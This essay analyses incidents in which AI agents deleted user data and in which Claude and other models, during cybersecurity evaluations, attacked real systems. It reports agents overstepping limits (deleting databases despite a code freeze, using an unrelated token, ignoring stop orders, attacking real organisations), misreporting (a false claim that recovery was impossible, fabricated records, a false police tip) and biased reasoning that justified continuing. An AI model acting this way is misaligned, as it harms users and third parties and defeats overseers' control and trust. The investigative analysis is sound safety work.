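Stale state affects AI agents in much the same way. In Ren and Zhang's example of the saved payment account, a fresh check at the moment of payment would have prevented the agent's mistake, just as one would have prevented the Enactor's. Limits on the number of orders or deletions also work for any kind of software, because they don't depend on whether its information is correct.

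The comparison with language models is weaker when the record is correct. Power Peg would have stopped if it had received the correct count, but a language model can have the correct information and still get the answer wrong, as some of Xu and colleagues' agents did with the renamed calendar field. The AWS and Knight incidents are therefore poor evidence that most AI failures are data failures, because neither system could misread correct data in this way.

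However, conventional software is not always easier to test, because a fixed rule gives the same result for the same readings only if events also happen in the same order. The AWS Enactors had presumably applied plans many times without trouble, but the fault appeared only when a delay, a newer plan and a clean-up coincided.

An AI agent in Enactor A's place might have noticed that its plan was forty versions behind, but it might still have used it. In the experiments on outdated memory, agents sometimes recognised that information was old and used it anyway. An agent that cleans up old files can also assume without checking, as B's clean-up did, that whatever is old is no longer in use.

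Zillow comes closest to the problem of learned models, because by 2021 the Zestimate was a neural network that related a home's features, its location and market trends to its value. Every past sale in its data may have been accurate, but the relationship between those sales and the prices buyers would pay a few months later had changed. Checking a version number or re-reading the records would not have revealed this change. Zillow could detect it only by comparing its forecasts with new sales, and it needed to limit its purchases until enough of those results had come in.

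## Incident reports of AI agents that destroyed data

AI agents that run commands on real computers have deleted files, emails and databases that their users wanted to keep. There is less evidence about these cases than about AWS or Knight Capital. Most of it comes from the people who lost the data, along with partial logs and short statements from the companies. It usually shows what the agent did, but less often what the agent took to be true when it acted.

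### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. He asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.

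The mistake was destructive because the Windows command for moving a file can also rename it. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it, but if nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file to that name. The table shows what happens to three files when an agent tries to move them to a folder called "new".

| Command | If the folder exists | If the folder does not exist |
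|---|---|---|
| Move a.txt to "new" | The folder holds a.txt | a.txt becomes a file called "new" |
| Move b.txt to "new" | The folder holds both files | b.txt replaces that file and takes its name |
| Move c.txt to "new" | The folder holds all three files | c.txt replaces b.txt, and only its contents survive |

The moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. An editor's note in the database links to what Gupta presented as the full log of the session.

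The agent assumed the folder existed, but listing the parent directory would have shown that it didn't. If the computer returned an error message, the agent misread adequate information, which is a model fault. Gemini later wrote that the command had probably failed without any message. In that case the agent had no confirmation that the folder existed, and moving everything without checking was a choice fault.

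### Claude Code and the linked folders

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives a detailed account in Russian in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer's post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

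In a case reported in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer asked an AI agent to repair files in a project that analysed historical data on stock options. The agent was told to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

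The mirror contained 614 junctions to the live project. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. The agent's clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions in place. A safe script would have removed the junctions without touching those files.

According to the developer's analysis, the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The other 87% were live files. The script also damaged the project's local Git repository, which stored earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

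The script treated the junctions as folders inside the mirror. An ordinary Windows directory listing labels junctions, so it would have shown the difference. The agent made a model fault if it had seen those labels, but a choice fault if it had never looked and ran a mass deletion on a guess about the folders.

The ten earlier successes were weak evidence that the eleventh job would be safe. Even if all the jobs had carried the same risk, ten successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The eleventh job also differed from the others because it required deleting a whole set of folders.

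### PocketOS and the production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. Press accounts differ on details, but there are two first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the hosting company.

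The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It needed a token, a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out at once. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

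Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could delete the production volume. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. He writes that every Railway token allowed deletion. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which to choose.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But the volume held production data. The agent would have found this out if it had checked which environments used the volume before the deletion.

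The agent could also have learned from Railway's documentation that the deletion was permanent. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) quoted the documentation's warning that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". At the time, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but no such period for one made by a program. A person or an agent familiar with the website could therefore have wrongly expected to be able to undo the deletion.

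If the agent really was guessing, this was a choice fault, because it took an irreversible step on a guess it could have checked. Even if the volume had held only test data, nobody had asked the agent to delete it or to use a token meant for something else.

Crane then wrongly believed that his recent backups were gone, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. He restored a copy that was three months old. Customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on its website. Railway later recovered the data, as both Crane and the company confirmed, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor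 goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, tested it for weeks on a small practice inbox before letting it work on her real email in February 2026. In a message that Willison reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without her approval. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part.

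Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary left out her instruction to wait.

If she is right, the agent acted as if it were free to delete when it still needed her approval. The original message would have revealed the mistake if the software had kept it in full. The classification again depends on what counts as the system. This is an upstream fault if the system is only the language model, which received a summary missing a crucial sentence, but a model fault if the system is the whole agent, which received the instruction and then discarded it.

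The lost instruction cannot explain why the agent kept going after Yue objected. In the screenshot Willison describes, she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. It kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The software may have held her messages in a queue until the current task finished, so the model never received them. If the model did receive them, continuing was a choice fault.

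Yue was not certain of the cause. She had already removed the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's settings, but wrote that she might have missed something. The website CoClaw points out that the public record does not independently confirm that compaction caused the loss.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that provides online programming tools. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which included records on 1,206 executives, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction not to change anything.

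The agent's belief about the database is the least certain part of the case. According to Fortune (2025), the agent later wrote that it had panicked when queries returned no results. It may have concluded that the database was already empty or broken, and that deleting it would do little harm. If so, counting the records in the live database would have revealed the error. But the freeze applied regardless of the database's state, so the deletion was a fault in the agent's choice even if it held this belief.

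The agent made its clearest factual error afterwards, when it told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every earlier version. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that he tried the restore function and it worked. He suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had accepted the answer, the loss would have become permanent. The Stack suggested that he should have read the documentation himself.

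Vanlightly observes in *Remediation* that the agents in the Replit and Gemini cases caused damage and then failed to repair it. A wrong belief about the damage can lead to further harm. For example, the Gemini agent might have overwritten the one surviving file if it had tried more commands to find the missing ones.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

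Some accounts present the case as deliberate deception. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent fabricated 4,000 user records to cover the damage. NDTV reported Lemkin's complaint that the agent kept hiding bugs with invented data and reports. Neither account establishes a motive. An agent can also invent records to make an application appear to work, which would be dishonest even without any attempt to hide the deletion.

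### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Much of what people have written about these agents' beliefs comes from explanations the agents gave after the damage, often because an angry user demanded them. Sarkar (2024) argues that a language model's explanation is an output like any other, with no special connection to the process that produced the original action. When the model writes an apology, its context already includes the outcome and the user's accusation, and a plausible apology will fit both.

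Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose an agent has deleted a volume, and we think it equally likely that it guessed wrongly about the volume or knew it was live. Suppose also that it would write "I guessed" 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Reading those words raises the probability of a wrong guess only from 50% to 53%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any of these agents.

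Several of the explanations did not fit the facts. Gemini wrote that it had sent Gupta's files to "an unknown location", but the commands had overwritten most of them. The discussion of anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* quotes this statement, and a commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* pointed out that it did not make sense.

Tom's Hardware reported that the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin prompted it to score the catastrophe, scored it 95 out of 100. Panic, a familiar human excuse, doesn't identify a particular belief behind the agent's actions. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff.

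Crane calls the PocketOS agent's reply a confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given, and quoted a rule against destructive Git commands. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, but the agent argued that the rule still applied because deleting a volume is worse than the rule's examples. That is a reasonable argument about the rule's purpose, but it does not show that the agent had considered the rule before it acted.

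Some statements in a confession can still be useful because investigators can check them. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read the documentation or checked whether the environments shared the volume. A complete log of its commands would confirm or refute both statements, but could not directly confirm that the agent had expected the deletion to affect only staging.

Agents can also help find the cause when they work from a log. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. According to a message quoted by Willison (2025), Claude then read the log and found that the deletion command listed three project folders followed by "~/", the symbol for the user's entire home folder. Anyone can confirm this by reading the command. tianpan.co's *LLM Self-Debugging* (2026) compares this kind of work to reading comprehension rather than introspection.

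Text an agent wrote before the outcome is better evidence than a later apology, because the outcome cannot have influenced it. The comment in OpenClaw's command shows that the loop was meant to clear out old mail, but it does not show whether the agent thought Yue had approved.

Training may make a model's explanations of what it did more honest. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* reports that OpenAI researchers have trained a model to explain how it carried out a task and admit to any bad behaviour, which it does most of the time. A model's reports of what it believed would still be harder to check than its reports of what it did, because there is usually no independent record of a belief to compare them with.

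### Excessive permissions or false beliefs

Many commentators blame the people who gave the agents so much access. Huang argues that users authorise a task, while the software controls individual operations such as running a command. A user can approve 47 operations in a row without approving their combined outcome. Huang also applies this argument to an Amazon coding tool that caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. Amazon's engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting the environment was the right repair.

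This argument combines two claims, that the agents had excessive permissions and that their authority was vague. The first is almost always true in a weak sense, since an agent can only delete data it can access. The problem is that it fits nearly any case, as does the claim that a wrong process model causes most accidents. A stricter version of the first claim requires that the agent had access its task did not need. The table applies this version to the five cases and compares it with the explanation that the agents acted on false beliefs.

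| Case | Did the agent have access it did not need? | Were its instructions vague about the harmful step? | Would a correct belief probably have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | No, because its task was to move these files | No | Yes, if it had known the folder was missing |
| Claude Code | Yes, it could delete files in the live project | No, it was to leave the originals alone | Yes, if it had known the folders were links |
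| PocketOS | Yes, its token covered the whole account | Partly, because the rule it quoted did not mention volumes | Probably, if its own explanation is accurate |
| OpenClaw | Yes, until Yue approved the deletions | No, it was to wait | Uncertain, because it also ignored orders to stop |
| Replit | Yes, it could change live data during a freeze | No, it was to change nothing | Uncertain, because the freeze applied either way |

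Excessive permissions best explain the Replit case. The agent disregarded a clear instruction, but it could not have deleted the live database if the development system had lacked access to it. Replit's remedy was to remove that access. But permissions do not explain why the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

The permissions argument applies least well to the Gemini case, because an agent cannot reorganise files without permission to move them. One restriction may even have made matters worse. According to Gemini's output, security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it could move files to a place that it could not inspect.

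Vague authority explains little in most of these cases, because Yue, Lemkin and the Claude Code user had each explicitly ruled out the harmful step. Huang acknowledges that Yue's request was specific and that the agent's memory system dropped it. Vague authority and false belief overlap as explanations in Yue's case, because an agent can hold a false belief about its own authority.

They also overlap at PocketOS, for a different reason. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The agent could find such a powerful credential because Crane had a false belief about it.

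The accidental deletions of home folders by OpenAI's model also resulted from both a mistake by the model and the access it had been given. In the statement that Willison quotes, Sottiaux added that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can change. Without full access, the model's mistake would usually have done little damage.

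In August 2026, Claude deleted the developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB data folder, including a week's work, while testing the safeguards of a cleanup script. Guillemot had asked for the script to remove temporary files left behind by other agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a collision between variables. The test ran where it could reach real files, although dummy files would have been enough.

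The two explanations lead to different repairs. Crane argues that a written rule is only advice to the model, and that tokens and servers have to enforce the limits. An engineer can restrict what a token allows without knowing what the agent believed, which helps a lot when the only evidence of that belief is an apology. However, some tasks require an agent to delete data. If Yue had approved a list of old emails for deletion, OpenClaw would have needed permission to delete them, and only a correct record of which emails she had approved would have protected the rest.

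## The Claude incidents of 2026: acting on a false statement by the operator

After the accidental deletions, people had little evidence beyond partial logs and the agents' own explanations. Anthropic had much better evidence when it found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had complete transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and could rerun the same models under altered conditions. Even so, within six weeks it had revised its view of what the models believed.

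The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact they did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other and a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that stop Anthropic's public products from helping with cyberattacks.

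Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth, which the first review had missed. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

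### Four incidents in seven runs

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software on a public repository, then got into a security company's database | Briefly noted the signs, decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Got into the systems of a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise and continued |
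| An internal research model | 1 | Got into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Decided that the whole internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Got into an outside system after making its own target unreachable | Almost never considered that the system might be unrelated to the exercise |

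Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Mythos 5 planned to publish a package on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company would install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this worry because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities and took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The organisations were genuine and the date was correct. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the true date can look wrong to it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

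Opus 4.7 made a different error. It correctly identified the company as real, with real users, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company shared the target's name and was reachable from the exercise. The model read and changed user records.

The research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It reasoned at length about whether the internet it had found was real and concluded that this internet was a sealed copy. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets.

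The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration, and it tried seven more times during the run. The model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. It treated the outside systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they were unrelated. Anthropic has not studied this incident as deeply as the others and considers it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

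### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up of the tests, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. It argued that the models had acted on a false belief, which they had formed "arguably reasonably" because the prompt stated that there was no internet access. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

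A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It still partly blamed the false statement about internet access and the fact that the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. It now found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In the three-question test, biased reasoning is a model fault and recklessness is a choice fault. Both can occur alongside the upstream fault in the prompt.

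An honest error and a biased one can look the same in a transcript, but they should respond differently to evidence. Someone who is honestly mistaken will change their mind given enough evidence, and will sometimes make mistakes that are inconvenient for them. Anthropic used several methods to look for such differences.

### Reading the evidence in isolation

Anthropic took the result of each action in the Mythos 5 run, such as a web page or an error message, and showed it to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results (1%) as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not said whether the other 27% were real.

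Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in its context prevented it. The comparison exaggerates the bias, though. The original model had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation because it had read the statement that there was no internet access, which the copies had not seen. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, a question the original model did not have to consider.

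Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how many results should be enough to outweigh a trusted statement. Suppose the operator's statement leaves only a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each result is twice as likely to come from a real internet as from a simulated one. After seven independent results, that chance should rise to 56%, and after 14, to more than 99%.

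But the results were not independent, because a faithful copy of the internet would make all of them look real. In July Anthropic pointed out that such exercises often contain realistic details for good reason. This defence gets weaker the more the supposed copy has to include. By the end, Mythos 5 had to assume that the exercise's designers had also built email providers, payment pages and several security firms' scanners.

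The research model showed a smaller gap. While it was deliberating about the internet, it read 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and most of the rest as ambiguous. A separate copy that saw the same items one at a time judged 66% to be real. Some of the evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did point to a simulation.

### Asking follow-up questions

Anthropic also stopped a transcript at different points, inserted a question from a human about whether Mythos 5's actions might affect real systems, and collected many answers. Just after the model had committed itself to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero around action 1,400, when it published the package. The model had become more confident that it was in a simulation while it collected evidence that it was not.

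The share jumped to about 40% after the software replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the model's accumulated reasoning had helped maintain its confidence.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. A belief about the network should not depend on who reads the answer. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or reduced its activities.

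In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then revised this to between 1% and 2% when challenged. If we take the first figure as sincere, the model still made a choice fault, because a one-in-twenty chance of attacking an outside organisation is much too great a risk to take to win an exercise.

The answers from Opus 4.7 support a similar judgement. In 89% of answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission. When the researchers then asked who had given this permission, it conceded every time that it had no permission. Asked to assign probabilities to what it was attacking, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

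A model's answer to a follow-up question, like an agent's apology, may not show what the model believed during the task. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed question about the internet.

### Rerunning edited transcripts

Edited reruns rely less on a model's reports about itself. The researchers edited the transcript, let the model continue from there with simulated responses, and checked whether it still acted harmfully. If a false belief caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed the behaviour.

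| Model | Change to the transcript | Share of reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Details altered to make the company look fictional | 100% |
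| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |

The result that most undermines the July account comes from Mythos 5. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which its reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change. In one rerun, it wrote that the site looked like the real one "or a very complete simulation" and that it would proceed regardless. This is a choice fault, because a model that isn't sure whether it is about to harm strangers should find out or stop.

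Yet a plain statement about the host did stop the model. Its belief about whether the target was real therefore had some influence on its actions, but it went ahead on very little evidence that the target was simulated and held back only when it was nearly certain that the target was real.

More evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, as we would expect if the model already knew this, but evidence about permission changed it a lot. This is consistent with the model falsely believing it had authority, although it had done almost nothing to check. In reruns of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

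The reruns also weakened the favourable interpretation in July of the research model's behaviour. After it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred turns. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might continue indefinitely.

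When given an instruction that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, this model did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Without that instruction, it kept looking for targets. When it received unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, still without the instruction, it left the real systems alone but always searched for others that might be simulated.

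Another test measured how much a model's earlier actions influence it to continue. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

Reruns have weaknesses too. The model continues from a transcript that already contains its own earlier misbehaviour, and it may detect that an inserted line or a simulated response is artificial. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

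### Looking at internal activity

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that the models had not written down. One of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a short plain-language description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's output described the environment as real. Another tool compares internal activity with the activity that usually precedes a particular word. The model's activity matched words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% of positions in similar sentences.

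These results are compatible with hidden doubt, but they are weak evidence for it. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and to interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often it gives the same description in an exercise that really is simulated. In 4% of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic points out, a model writing an argument for continuing would fit that description even if it were sincere.

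Anthropic found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. That the model knew the truth and concealed it remains unproven. Its reasoning could have been biased without deliberate concealment, just as a person can reach a convenient conclusion without noticing how.

### Recreating the incidents

Four incidents are too few to show how often models behave like this, so Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation. Another AI model simulated the environment and presented a capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. Across 150 runs, the researchers counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting harmful software or breaking into an outsider's system.

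| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic emphasises the improvement from Mythos 5 to its two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The table also shows that those two did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The table is therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that Claude models are steadily improving.

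In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had stated that something about the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people or organisations it met for bots or actors.

Either a false belief or a habit of adopting whatever belief permits the action would explain this pattern. The simulation cannot distinguish between these explanations because the belief was true there. If the supposed people in the exercise write like language models, it is reasonable to conclude that they are not people. The percentages also do not show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the model that played the environment was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

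### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In a separate case, nobody had told the models that they were offline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions.

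In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas".

This kind of behaviour therefore did not require the false statement about internet access. However, AISI had made a different mistake by misconfiguring the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended limits. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

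In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting the model's belief would have stopped the attack. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. There they edited the software's summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

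After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

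This gap between answers and actions could mean that the model knew about the harm and went ahead, or that it had the information but did not think about it unless asked. The written reasoning supports the second explanation in many cases. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Desktop agents in the earlier experiments on blind goal-directedness mostly failed to recognise harm in much the same way. A model that never considers the people its actions could harm has made a choice fault if it could easily have considered them, whatever it would have answered if asked.

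Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also keep this file, so it isn't evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones.

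That one-sidedness is good evidence of bias, because careless errors should favor both conclusions. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also studied a case in which the maintainer really was simulated. When a person is real, most arguments that they are real will be sound, so there are fewer opportunities to make a bad one.

In a broader test, the same team gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Claude models' rates are much lower than in Anthropic's recreation, partly because AISI counted only the final step of an attack here, while Anthropic counted any severely harmful action along the way.

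The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from models behaving well when they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the cause as a point of disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, which has emphasised changes in training.

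### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, describes a milder incident that did not involve a hacking exercise. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the task of making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model did so on 18 July, on a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia.

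The page had a police tip form. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

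As far as we know, the operator had told Haiku 4.5 nothing false. The instructions were incomplete, but the page showed that the form went to the police and concerned a real death. If the model treated the form as a practice exercise, that was a model fault, because it had enough information to tell that the form was real. If it understood where the form went, inventing a witness statement was a choice fault. Anthropic has published no reruns or follow-up questions for this case that would help decide between these explanations. It considers this and the other actions in the October report much less severe than the break-ins.

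### Honest error, biased reasoning or a story that continues

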